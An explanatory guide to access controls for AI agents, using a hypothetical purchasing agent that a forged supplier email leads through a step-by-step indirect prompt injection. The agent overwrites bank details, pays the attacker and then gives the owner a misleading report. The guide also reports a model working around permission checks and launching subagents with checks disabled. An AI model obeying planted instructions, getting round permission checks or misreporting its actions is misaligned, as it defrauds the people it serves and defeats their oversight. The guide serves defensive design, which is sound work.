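# Risk-based access controls for AI agents: least-privilege tools, step-up authentication and default-deny outbound actions

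## What agents can do and why their permissions matter

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through software tools until it completes a task. Companies use agents to sort email, write code, book travel and pay bills, so they give agents access to mailboxes, files and accounts. Access controls are the rules that determine what an agent may do with that access, and the programs that enforce those rules. Risk-based controls apply stricter checks to actions that could do more harm. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a price list without approval but need a person's approval to send money to an unfamiliar account. These controls matter because agents routinely read text written by strangers, and that text can change what an agent does next.

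Three controls provide most of the protection. Least privilege grants an agent only the permissions its current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs them. Step-up authentication requires a person to prove their identity again, or more strongly, before a particular action. Default deny blocks everything that no rule expressly allows. It matters most for outbound actions, which move data, messages or money out of the agent's environment.

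### The agent loop

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) divides an agent into a model, a set of tools and a context. The context is a running text that contains, in order, the developer's instructions and the list of tools, the user's request, and every action so far with its result. At each step, the surrounding program sends the whole context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request with a tool name and arguments, such as `send_email(to, body)`. The program runs the call, adds the result to the context and sends everything to the model again.

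A hypothetical AI purchasing agent at a small firm reads supplier email, compares prices on the web, updates an order sheet, writes to suppliers and pays about 300 invoices a month, most under 2,000 euros, from 40 approved suppliers. When the owner asks it to process the morning's invoices, the agent fetches the inbox, looks up the matching orders, pays and reports back. Nobody at the firm wrote that sequence down beforehand. The model chooses each tool call based on what the last one returned, which lets it handle an invoice in an odd format or a supplier who answers the wrong question.

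This is also the weakness, because the owner's request and the supplier's email reach the model as the same kind of input. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the model receives one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Kim, Choi and Lee point to a protection that ordinary computers have, the no-execute bit, which is a hardware setting that stops the processor from running stored data as if it were a program. Language models have no counterpart to it, so anything in the context can influence the next action.

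In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. According to a short history by AI Engineer, Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, and Greshake and collaborators demonstrated the indirect form in 2023.

Many outside instructions are legitimate, so teaching the model to ignore all of them would not work. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of tool documentation, which comes from outside and is useful only if it changes the agent's behaviour. A purchasing agent should likewise follow a supplier's instruction to "please quote the order number with your payment". An attack differs from these instructions in its source and in how far it changes the task, and current agents are poor at identifying the source.

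### One forged email, call by call

Suppose one of the morning's six emails is forged. It uses the name of an approved paper supplier, but its reply address is on a lookalike domain. The sender attaches an invoice for 1,850 euros with new bank details and asks for the firm's current supplier list "to complete the account change".

1. The agent calls `read_inbox()`, and the forged text enters the context along with the genuine messages.
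2. It calls `read_sheet("orders")` and finds an open order with the paper supplier, so the invoice looks due.
3. It calls `read_sheet("suppliers")` and receives all 40 records, with contacts, agreed prices and account numbers.
4. It calls `update_sheet()` and overwrites the paper supplier's account number with the attacker's.
5. It calls `create_payment()`, and 1,850 euros leave the firm.
6. It calls `send_email()` with the supplier list attached.
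7. It tells the owner that it has processed all six invoices.

Each of these calls is well formed, and the attacker needed no password or software bug. The bland report at the end may also be the attacker's doing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which, for most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final response gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded thousands of times. A log of tool calls would reveal the fraud, but few owners check one daily.

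How much damage the same email could do depends on what the firm's agent is allowed to do. If the agent can only read the inbox and edit the order sheet, the worst outcome is a wrong cell in a spreadsheet. If it has full online banking rights, the firm could lose its entire account balance. Microsoft also warns in its guidance on agent identity that connections that each seem harmless, such as those to a mailbox, a file store and a code repository, can together allow actions that nobody authorized as a whole.

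The three controls act at different calls. Least privilege acts at calls 3 and 4, because processing an invoice requires access to only one supplier's record and no permission to change bank details. Step-up authentication acts at call 5. Because the account number is new, the owner has to prove their identity and review the payee and amount before the bank receives anything. Default deny acts at call 6, because the lookalike domain is not on the allowlist, the firm's list of permitted destinations. It could also stop call 5 if the firm keeps an allowlist of payees. This overlap is useful because suppliers do sometimes change banks, and a hurried owner may confirm a change that looks routine.

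A subtler version of the attack contains no requests. The email is an ordinary invoice except for a false account number. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, class this separately as malicious data injection, and one of their examples is an attacker supplying the values for sensitive financial parameters. There is no planted instruction for the model to refuse or a filter to detect. Checking the account number works equally well against both versions.

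### Whose authority the agent uses

The attacker could not pay themselves from the firm's account, so they got the agent to do it. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Kim, Choi and Lee describe the same situation as privilege escalation, because the attacker gains the agent's privileges. They trace it to the usual design, in which an agent may call any of its tools at any time, whatever it has just read.

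The forged payment passes two checks, authentication and authorization, but goes through without a third, approval. People often confuse the three. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. The bank's system authenticates the agent by its access token, a credential that shows what a program may do, and the token is genuine. Authorization determines what that identity may do. The token covers payments, so the bank accepts the request. Approval is a person's decision to allow a particular action, and nobody approved this payment.

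Strengthening one of them does little for the others. A better login for the agent would have changed nothing, because no one was impersonating the agent. Approval without authentication is also weak, because anyone who finds the owner's laptop unlocked could type "yes" into a chat window. Step-up authentication combines the two by verifying the identity of the person who approves a specific action.

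Microsoft observes that teams often don't decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, under permissions a user has delegated to it, or under a mix of the two. After an incident, the logs may then show which tool ran but not who authorized it. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity and a named human owner. It also recommends that every downstream service recheck roles and permissions on each call, rather than trust that an earlier component has checked them.

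### How far training and filters go

Permissions would matter less if models could reliably refuse planted instructions, and developers have made real progress on this. In a competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly from late 2025, and succeeded 8,648 times. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model carries out the attacker's goal, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

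Participants saw the conversation that preceded their attack and knew exactly which tool call to target, which a real fraudster usually would not. Dziemian and colleagues present these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, the rates are per attempt, and an attacker can easily send many emails. If each forged email independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 200 would succeed would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but successes in the competition accumulated at a roughly constant rate.

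Newer models resist these attacks better. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a broader test from Gray Swan, the security firm behind the competition, attackers succeeded against it in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls the model the company's most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan continued to hold rounds of the competition up to August 2026, and the harms participants try to cause include unintended financial transactions.

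A model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. VentureBeat compared the published results for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model. In a constrained coding environment, it withstood all 200 attack attempts. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, and even with them the figure reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when attacks come directly through chat and higher rates when they come through tools and external content, such as a forged invoice.

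Attackers who adapt to a defence are the hardest test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but more than 90% of the tailored attacks succeeded against most of them. The paper's search method has a language model propose attack texts, scores the results and mutates the promising ones. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, but it let through 96% of attacks from the search method. Of four filters that scan text for injections, three let through more than 90% of attacks and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. In a separate contest with over 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every case tested.

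Those attackers had large computing budgets, and the search method received the detectors' confidence scores, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a small-time invoice fraudster would get through. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks. The firm should prefer a model at 2% to one at 8%, but it should not rely on the model alone to keep strangers out of its bank account.

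### Why the check belongs outside the model

The enforcement point is the component that allows or blocks an action. For the purchasing agent, it could be a small program between the agent and the bank that receives the `create_payment()` call and compares the account number with a list. The comparison gives the same result even if an attacker completely fools the model.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare models with the trusted computing base, the parts of a system on which its security depends. In ordinary systems, these are hardware, operating system kernels and similar components that behave predictably. Models don't behave predictably, and nobody can prove in advance that one will always apply a policy correctly. If a model correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the remaining 1%. AI Engineer traces the principle of restricting access to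 Saltzer and Schroeder, who in 1975 set out rules for checking every protected access, denying it where permission is absent, and granting only the necessary authority.

A newer concern is that agents may bypass permission checks even when no attacker is involved. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized, and very rare cases of it launching subordinate agents with the checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. An enforcement point therefore has to run where the agent cannot edit or disable it.

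An enforcement point outside the model has less information than the model about what the user wants. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service. The request implies permission to open one page and write in one box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right permissions change, and no developer is there to specify them. Policy systems such as Progent, discussed in "Checking every tool call against a policy", try to solve this problem. Enforcement also depends on the form of the tools. A program can check the account number in a call to `create_payment()`, but a mouse click at some position on a screen gives it almost nothing to check.

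### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for identifying the agents that most need such controls. It describes agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Instructions in the untrusted content can make such an agent leak the data to whoever wrote them. Even loading an image from a web address, or showing the user a link to click, can send the data out. Willison lists cases in Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub's official tool server, Slack and many other products, and notes that vendors fixed most of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. They did not have to stop the model from following the instructions, which is a fair argument for default-deny outbound actions.

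Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design limit. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three, and cannot restart with a fresh context, should not work autonomously. It needs supervision through human approval or some other reliable validation. Meta gives the example of an email assistant. A developer could let it read email only from trusted senders (removing A), deny it access to sensitive data and systems (removing B), or have a person check its drafts to strangers before they are sent (limiting C).

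The important difference is in the last property. Willison, writing as simonw (2025), acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft, while "changing state" covers the other harm an agent can do with its tools. In the forged-email attack, the trifecta covers call 6, which leaked the supplier list, but not the payment.

Willison later objected that the diagram in Meta's version marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, though it can do harm without any private data. An online discussion of *New prompt injection papers* repeated the objection. How much this matters depends on how a developer reads [B]. If the bank account counts as a "sensitive system", the forged payment involves all three properties and the rule catches it. This broad reading is the one to use, because someone who reads [B] as private data alone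 could build an agent that has never seen a confidential file, pays any invoice it receives, and still appears to comply.

The purchasing agent has all three properties, however they are interpreted. The firm can move some of the work, such as comparing prices, to a separate session with no supplier list or payment tool. Paying invoices is harder to separate because the invoice is itself the untrusted input. Having the owner approve every payment would satisfy the rule but require about 14 confirmations each working day, and Meta notes that compliant designs can still fail when users blindly confirm warnings.

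### The threat model

A threat model is a description of the attackers a defence is meant to stop and the assumptions behind that defence. The attacker here is an outsider who can send the agent email or publish pages it will read, and who can study the defences and try again. The attacker may also have taken over a real supplier's mailbox, but does not have the owner's login or control of the firm's computers. The owner is honest but not a security expert.

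Kim, Choi and Lee consider much the same attacker. They assume that tools work as their developers intended, and they leave supply-chain attacks to other defences. That assumption is questionable when a firm connects third-party tools, because an attacker can hide instructions in a tool's name or description, as Kim, Liu and colleagues note in their survey. Rules about calling tools offer little protection unless the firm has first reviewed the tools themselves.

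Access controls govern an agent's actions, so they do not stop harm caused by its text responses. A web page with a false price can lead the agent to recommend the more expensive supplier, and there is no tool call to block. Worse, the agent might falsely tell the owner that the paper supplier has confirmed its new bank details, and the owner might then make the transfer by hand. Meta says its rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's response, hallucinations or ordinary mistakes. Permission checks also do not detect a 200-euro overcharge by an approved supplier paid at its usual account, so the firm still needs someone to compare the invoice with the order.

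## Sorting actions into risk tiers

If the owner had to approve every payment, the agent would interrupt them about 14 times a day. If the owner approved none, the forged invoice would go through. Risk tiers are a way between the two. A risk tier is a class of actions that share the same required checks because their possible harm is similar. The firm sets its tiers before the agent starts work, in four steps:

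1. List every action the agent can take, including those nobody expects it to use.
2. Rate each action for the harm it could do and for how easily an outsider could bring it about.
3. Assign each action to a tier.
4. Attach the tier's checks at the enforcement point, and block any action that is not on the list.

### Listing the actions

The list of actions should cover everything the tools permit, which is often more than the job needs. A mail connector installed to read invoices may also be able to delete messages or forward the whole inbox. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a framework for small and medium-sized companies, recommends a one-page "agent charter" that names the agent's purpose, data sources, human owner, shutdown procedure, and allowed and forbidden actions. The forbidden actions deserve as much care as the allowed ones, because a connector's unused functions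 are easy to forget.

Tools and actions do not match one to one. `create_payment()` is a single tool, but sending 60 euros to a supplier of ten years needs different checks from sending 1,500 euros to a stranger. The firm should therefore split a tool into several entries when its arguments change the possible harm. Sometimes it should instead merge several tools into one entry. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, point out that many search tools do the same thing, and that separate rules for each would soon be inconsistent and out of date.

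### Five things to rate

An action's risk depends partly on how fully it can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents whose instructions change during a task, divides actions into four classes. Some change nothing, such as opening an invoice. Some can be reversed exactly, such as editing a cell in a sheet that keeps old versions. Some can be undone only at a cost, such as placing an order that the supplier will cancel for a fee. Others cannot be undone, such as sending the supplier list to a stranger. A better model or prompt cannot make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it. A bank transfer to a fraudster can change class within hours, because the bank may be able to recall it only until the fraudster moves the money.

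The size of the loss is the amount the firm would not recover. For a payment, most of the information needed to estimate it is in the tool call's arguments. For an edit to the order sheet, the loss is the value of whatever someone later buys or ships because of the wrong entry.

Data sensitivity captures harm that the reversibility rating misses. Reading the supplier list changes nothing, but a later call can send it out. How harmful that call is depends on whether the list goes to the owner, an approved supplier or an unknown address.

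The last factor is whether untrusted text supplied the arguments. Paying 1,850 euros to the account number in the firm's records is much safer than paying it to a number copied from an email, although the two calls look alike. The enforcement point can remove most of this risk by ignoring the number the agent passes and looking up the stored one.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar list for deciding when to interrupt a person, and adds novelty and the agent's confidence. Novelty is useful because a first payment to an account deserves more suspicion than a fiftieth. Confidence is a poor indicator of fraud because a successful injection can leave the agent with high confidence that it is following the owner's wishes. The guide also recommends approval for every irreversible action, including emails and purchases. Following this advice would bring back the 14 daily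 confirmations and add one for each email.

It helps to separate how much harm an illegitimate action would do from how easily an outsider could cause it. Reversibility, loss and sensitivity mostly affect the harm, while the destination and the origin of the arguments mostly affect how easily an outsider could cause the action. An ordinary payment to a stored account could do some harm, but an outsider would struggle to redirect it, so logging it is enough. A payment to an account number from an email could do the same harm and is easy to redirect, so a person should see it. Averaging the ratings for these five factors would be a mistake, because four mild ratings could hide a severe one.

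### Rating whole agents

Several published frameworks rate the agent as a whole. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, action authority, reversibility, data sensitivity and the paths by which data can leave. An agent that scores 1 on every dimension is in Tier 1, or low risk. Any score of 3 puts an agent in Tier 3, as does full autonomy, on the principle that low scores elsewhere should not offset a single serious danger. Most other agents are in Tier 2. The framework also computes an average, but this adds little because the average cannot reach the threshold of 1.5 unless some dimension scores 2 or more.

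Liu and colleagues illustrate the method by scoring a typical agent of each of seven types. Transaction agents, which carry out purchases and payments, total 15 points, an average of 1.25, which places them in Tier 2. That result depends on scores of 1 for both action authority and reversibility. But under the rubric, a 1 in action authority is reserved for agents that only read or advise, and "full transaction execution authority" scores a 3. An agent that can pay invoices on its own should therefore be in Tier 3. Tool-using agents, a category that also fits the purchasing agent, total 25 points and are in Tier 3.

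The scores are illustrative, and Liu and colleagues call Tier 2 arguably the lowest level for any customer-facing transaction agent. They also acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and in this example a single judgement changes which controls the agent needs. If its action authority is scored 1, an agent that moves money shares a tier with a chatbot that answers questions from internal documents. If it is scored 3, the agent needs controls such as third-party validation and regulatory reporting, and possibly board approval.

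Neither result would determine how the firm's enforcement point should handle a particular call. A Tier 3 agent still mostly reads email, and a Tier 2 agent can still send 1,850 euros to a fraudster. A single rating doesn't show which actions carry the risk, so it leads either to checks on everything or to too few checks on payments. It is better suited to decisions about the whole agent, such as who must sign off on its deployment.

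Khoo, Foo and Lee's Agentic Risk and Capability framework from Singapore, also abbreviated ARC, is finer-grained and rates capabilities such as "business transactions" or "file and data management". An organisation keeps a register of risks, each linked to a capability, a component or a design choice. For each agent, it rates the applicable risks from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and discards those below its chosen threshold. It then applies the controls listed for the remaining risks. Some controls are compulsory, it may adapt others, and the rest are recommended only for high-risk systems.

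Khoo and colleagues assess a hypothetical research agent that searches the web. Of 38 applicable risks, 10 meet the threshold, and these require 17 controls. One of the 10 is prompt injection through malicious websites, which has an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 5. A hypothetical coding agent has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 meet the threshold, partly because it can do more and partly because its owner chose a stricter threshold.

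This is much closer to what the purchasing firm needs, because it connects each danger to something the agent does and to a control. But "business transactions" still covers both the 60-euro payment to an old supplier and the 1,500-euro payment to a stranger. The firm has to divide that capability further, by payee and amount, before a program can enforce the distinction.

### From risk tokens to risk budgets

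The idea of rating each access separately is older than AI agents. In 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, criticised how the Defense Department classified secrets. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the panel objected that the system tried to minimise risk, and wanted the government to decide how many leaks it could tolerate and then share information up to that limit. The Washington Times (2004) reported that the panel also wanted to assess the risk of each transaction instead of relying on a document's label. For example, showing a cleared reader a document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing over a paper copy.

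The panel proposed a unit for this, a risk token, equal to the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on screen for one day. Riskier kinds of access would require more tokens.

JASON gave no method for calculating the prices. *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007) supplied one by defining risk as the probability of damage multiplied by its value. Its model allows access when the risk is below a "soft boundary" and denies it above a "hard boundary". Between the two, it allows access with a safeguard, such as closer auditing or a charge against the user's risk budget, which works like a line of credit. A hedge fund manager could look up sensitive data on any one stock, but the budget would run out long before the manager had seen everything. *Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2008) then proposed markets for access.

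*Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) extended charging to permissions that people already hold through their jobs. Users could also buy permissions outside their role at a higher price, and their budget capped the total damage they could do. The work was partly motivated by a study of eight Norwegian hospitals, where 17% of all accesses to patient records went through an emergency override, too many for the hospitals to realistically check for misuse.

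These schemes were a poor fit for people. A nurse would have to weigh a price before opening a record, and an administrator would have to set a price for every task. Salim and colleagues left it to a future empirical study to find out whether staff would hoard their budgets and avoid necessary work, or spend everything just before a reset. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) argue that software agents remove some of these obstacles, because an agent can compare prices at every step without getting tired. But an agent has no fear of an audit, so a program has to enforce the budget. They propose giving an agent few permissions and extending them for a task.

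A small firm can use this work without any tokens. Cheng and colleagues' three bands correspond closely to risk tiers in which some actions run, some never do, and the rest need an additional check. The hard part is deciding which actions in the middle tier should interrupt a person.

### When to interrupt a person

Asking for approval has a cost, and it only helps if the person notices when something is wrong. Both effects fit into a simple rule. Let

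- p be the chance that the action is illegitimate,
- L the loss in euros that the firm could not recover,
- d the chance that the person, when asked, catches an illegitimate action,
- c the cost of asking, in euros.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the firm pays c every time and still loses L when the action is illegitimate and the person misses it, for a total of c + p × (1 − d) × L. Asking is cheaper when

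c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L, which simplifies to **p × L × d > c**.

The cost c includes attention and delay. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) divides the cost the same way in a model of agents that ask people to clarify a task, with a fee for each answer and a further charge for each period of waiting. If the owner's time is worth 40 euros an hour and a request takes 90 seconds, c is 1 euro, provided that delaying the payment costs nothing.

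The table applies the rule to two payments. The probabilities are assumptions for the sake of the example.

| Payment | p | L | d | p × L × d | c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 euros to a new payee | 0.5% | 1,500 euros | 0.6 | 4.50 euros | 1 euro | Ask |
| 60 euros to a known payee | 0.01% | 60 euros | 0.6 | 0.0036 euros | 1 euro | Do not ask |

For the new payee, each request saves 4.50 euros on average and costs 1 euro. For the known payee, it saves about a third of a cent.

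The rule leaves out the harm from refusing a genuine invoice, which might mean a late fee or an annoyed supplier. If such refusals are common, their expected cost should be added to c. The value of d also falls as requests become more frequent, because people who see many requests tend to approve them without checking (see "Asking a person to authenticate before a risky action"). Needless requests about small payments therefore weaken the owner's protection against large ones. If d fell from 0.6 to 0.1, asking about the 1,500 euros would save only 0.75 euros and would no longer be worthwhile.

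### How far to trust the estimates

The owner can estimate L and c reasonably well, but p is close to a guess. To deal with this, the owner can calculate how wrong the guess could be before the decision changes. For the 60-euro payment, asking becomes worthwhile only if p exceeds 2.8%, nearly 280 times the assumed value, so the decision not to ask is safe. For the 1,500-euro payment, the break-even point is 0.11%, so the decision would change if the true probability were less than about a quarter of the assumed 0.5%.

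The firm's own records help only with common actions. Suppose it has paid 3,600 invoices to known payees in a year without any fraud. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true fraud rate could still be as high as 3 in 3,600, or about 0.08%. At that rate, the break-even loss is 1 ÷ (3/3,600 × 0.6), or 2,000 euros, so the firm can reasonably let the agent pay known suppliers up to about that amount without asking. If the firm also paid 20 new payees without fraud, a similar calculation shows that the fraud rate for them could be as high as 14%, because 20 cases are far too few to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one.

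Estimating p from past records also works only if attackers do not adapt. Once fraudsters learn that the agent pays a certain kind of invoice without asking, they will send more of that kind, and p will rise.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that such probabilities are guesses, and say that every access policy rests on guesses about future behaviour. They argue that people can still rank two actions by likelihood of misuse without putting a number on either. Sorting actions into tiers requires only this ranking and a few cut-offs. For example, the firm can be confident that a new account number from an email is riskier than a stored one without knowing either probability.

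The rule fails for losses that are rare and very large. Suppose a single transfer could empty the firm's account of 80,000 euros, and the owner puts the chance of an illegitimate attempt at 1 in 100,000. Then p × L × d is 0.48 euros, less than the cost of asking, so under the rule the agent should go ahead. This is bad advice, partly because the firm takes about 28 years to make 100,000 payments and so can't check the estimate. The firm also might not survive losing the 80,000 euros, even if the average loss per payment is small.

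Thresholds on likelihood have the same weakness. A firm that uses the Singapore framework with a likelihood cut-off of 4 out of 5 would discard a catastrophic risk rated 2 for likelihood. For losses it could not absorb, the firm should set a fixed rule that no estimate can override. Parkinson and colleagues similarly conclude that authority should be either off limits or subject to approval at each use if its misuse would be irreversible.

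### Four tiers for the purchasing agent

The table below sorts the purchasing agent's main actions. The 2,000-euro limit comes from the calculation for known payees, and the 20,000-euro limit is a loss the owner has decided the firm could not absorb.

| Tier | What happens | Actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run freely | The call goes through. | Open supplier email; read approved price sites; read an open order and the record of the supplier concerned; draft a reply | These change nothing and send no private data out. |
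| Run and log | The call goes through. A log keeps the old and new values, and the owner reviews it weekly. | Correct a quantity or date in the order sheet; answer a routine question at a supplier's stored address; pay up to 2,000 euros to a supplier's stored account against an open order | The loss is small or repairable, and an outsider cannot choose the destination. |
| Step-up authentication | The call waits until the owner proves their identity and approves the exact details. | Pay a new payee or a changed account; pay more than 2,000 euros; place an order above 2,000 euros; send a document to an approved supplier | The loss could be large or permanent, or an email supplied a critical argument. |
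| Never | The enforcement point refuses. | Change stored bank details; send out the supplier list; write to an unlisted address; pay more than 20,000 euros; alter permissions, tiers or the log; anything not listed above | The agent's work does not require it, or the firm could not absorb the loss. |

"Never" applies only to the agent. The owner can still change a supplier's bank details by hand after phoning the supplier, and can make a 25,000-euro transfer through the bank's website. Koch and Wellbrock likewise list autonomous high-value payments among the unsuitable starting points for a small company.

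The number of interruptions is manageable. If 20 invoices a month exceed 2,000 euros and another three go to new or changed accounts, the owner receives 23 requests to approve payments, or about one each working day. If the real number is much higher, the owner should check whether a frequent action is in the wrong tier before clicking "approve" becomes a habit.

A firm without records can begin with stricter tiers and relax them later. Koch and Wellbrock describe three patterns that work well as stages. A read-first agent searches, compares and drafts, but cannot write to any system. A prepare-and-approve agent fills in the payment or email and waits for a person. A standard-case agent completes narrowly defined cases alone and hands off every exception. The purchasing agent could spend its first months preparing payments for approval, which would also show how often the owner finds something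 wrong.

### Fixed tiers and live scores

With fixed tiers, the same action with the same arguments always gets the same check. A live risk score also depends on circumstances, such as the time of day, the supplier's recent behaviour or what the agent has just read. Cheng and colleagues designed their boundaries to change with circumstances. In their example, a brokerage widens access to sensitive data during a market upheaval, when slow decisions are expensive, and tightens it again afterwards.

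Live scores can catch risky actions that the table misses. The table puts a 1,900-euro invoice from a supplier who normally charges 200 in the "run and log" tier, although most owners would want to see it. But scores are harder to explain and test, and an attacker can influence some of their inputs. Someone who has taken over a supplier's mailbox could first send several small, genuine-looking invoices to make a larger one seem normal. If a language model calculates the score, an injected instruction might change it directly.

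A small firm does best to treat the fixed tier as a minimum. Live signals may move an action to a stricter tier but never to a looser one. An unusual amount or a recent change of contact details would then send a payment to the owner for approval. A new account number would still require step-up authentication, even with a clean history. An attacker who manipulates the signals therefore gains nothing beyond what the table already permits.

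Fixed tiers also become outdated when the agent changes. Liu and colleagues recommend a new assessment whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change. An update that adds automatic forwarding to the mail connector is enough to warrant one, although the firm is safe until then if the enforcement point blocks unlisted actions.

### Harmless actions that combine

An action may need a different tier when it is part of a sequence. Suppose the order sheet contains a delivery address, and the firm lets the agent correct it under "run and log", since anyone can restore the old value. A thief then sends a forged email saying that the warehouse has moved. The agent edits the address and later sends the supplier a routine confirmation that includes it, after which restoring the old address in the sheet no longer undoes the change. Both actions are in the second tier, but together they send 1,800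 euros' worth of paper to the thief.

Information can combine in the same way. An agent may be allowed to read one supplier's agreed prices and to answer routine questions from a competing supplier. If it does both in one session, its answer may contain the prices. Khoo and colleagues count such interactions between capabilities among the risks that remain after an organisation has applied its controls. The Agents Rule of Two addresses part of the problem because it applies to everything an agent can do within a session, not just to single calls.

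Repetition is a third way to incur a large loss. Thirty payments of 1,900 euros each stay under the limit, but they add up to 57,000 euros. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) studied this effect in groups of agents acting for the same principal. Checks on single actions approved every action, yet the total risk exceeded the limit by up to 48 times. Adding each action's risk to a shared running total before the action took effect kept the total within the limit, as long as the amounts added were correct. The purchasing firm can similarly use a daily cap, and "Limiting fraud and money laundering through agents that pay" explains how to set one.

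The owner can find dangerous sequences in advance by checking which later actions depend on each value the agent may change. The delivery address determines where goods go, so changing it should move to the step-up tier along with new bank accounts. An internal note on an order affects nothing else, so it can stay in its current tier. The owner can also check where each piece of information could end up after the agent reads it. For example, if the agent has opened one supplier's prices, an email to any other supplier in the same session should wait for approval.

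## Giving an agent few permissions and extending them for a task

Under the firm's tiers, the enforcement point blocks the purchasing agent from changing a supplier's bank details. Giving the agent no permission to make the change is safer still, because the attempt then fails even if somebody has connected a new tool and forgotten to route it through the enforcement point. But an agent's needs vary between tasks and nobody can list them all in advance, so the usual approach is to start the agent with very few permissions and add more when a task requires them.

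### An identity of its own

The firm can limit the agent's permissions separately from the owner's only if the agent has its own identity. The quickest way to set up the purchasing agent is to give it the owner's passwords for the mailbox and the bank. The bank then can't tell the agent's payments from the owner's, so it can't set a lower limit for the agent, and its log records every payment as the owner's. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, describes this kind of sharing as already common. Sharing passwords leaves nobody clearly accountable, which matters most for transactions such as payments, where a party shouldn't be able to deny its actions later.

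A static API key, a fixed string that a program sends with each request, is little better. As NIST points out, the key doesn't prove who is using it, and it usually gives access to everything the service offers. People also leave these keys in configuration files and logs, where an agent looking for a way to finish its task may find and use them.

| Credential | What the log shows | How the owner stops the agent |
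|---|---|---|
| The owner's password | The owner paid | Change the password and sign in again everywhere |
| A static key shared by several programs | Someone with the key paid | Replace the key in every program that uses it |
| The agent's own identity | The purchasing agent paid on the owner's behalf | Disable that identity |

A separate account does not help much if it has too many permissions. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a procurement agent that a hurried team connects through an existing service account, an account meant for programs, with broad purchasing rights. Within two weeks, the agent has placed orders outside company policy, renewed contracts at outdated prices, and changed suppliers' bank details while trying to correct data. The finance system has approved the bank detail changes automatically. All this happens without an attacker, because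 the account allows far more than the job requires and no named person is responsible for the agent.

Like Microsoft, NIST recommends a separate identity for each agent, tied to the person or system that operates it. Keeping that identity separate is harder when the agent runs on the owner's laptop under the owner's user account, because the agent can open everything the owner can. A sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can use only a few files and programs, removes most of that access.

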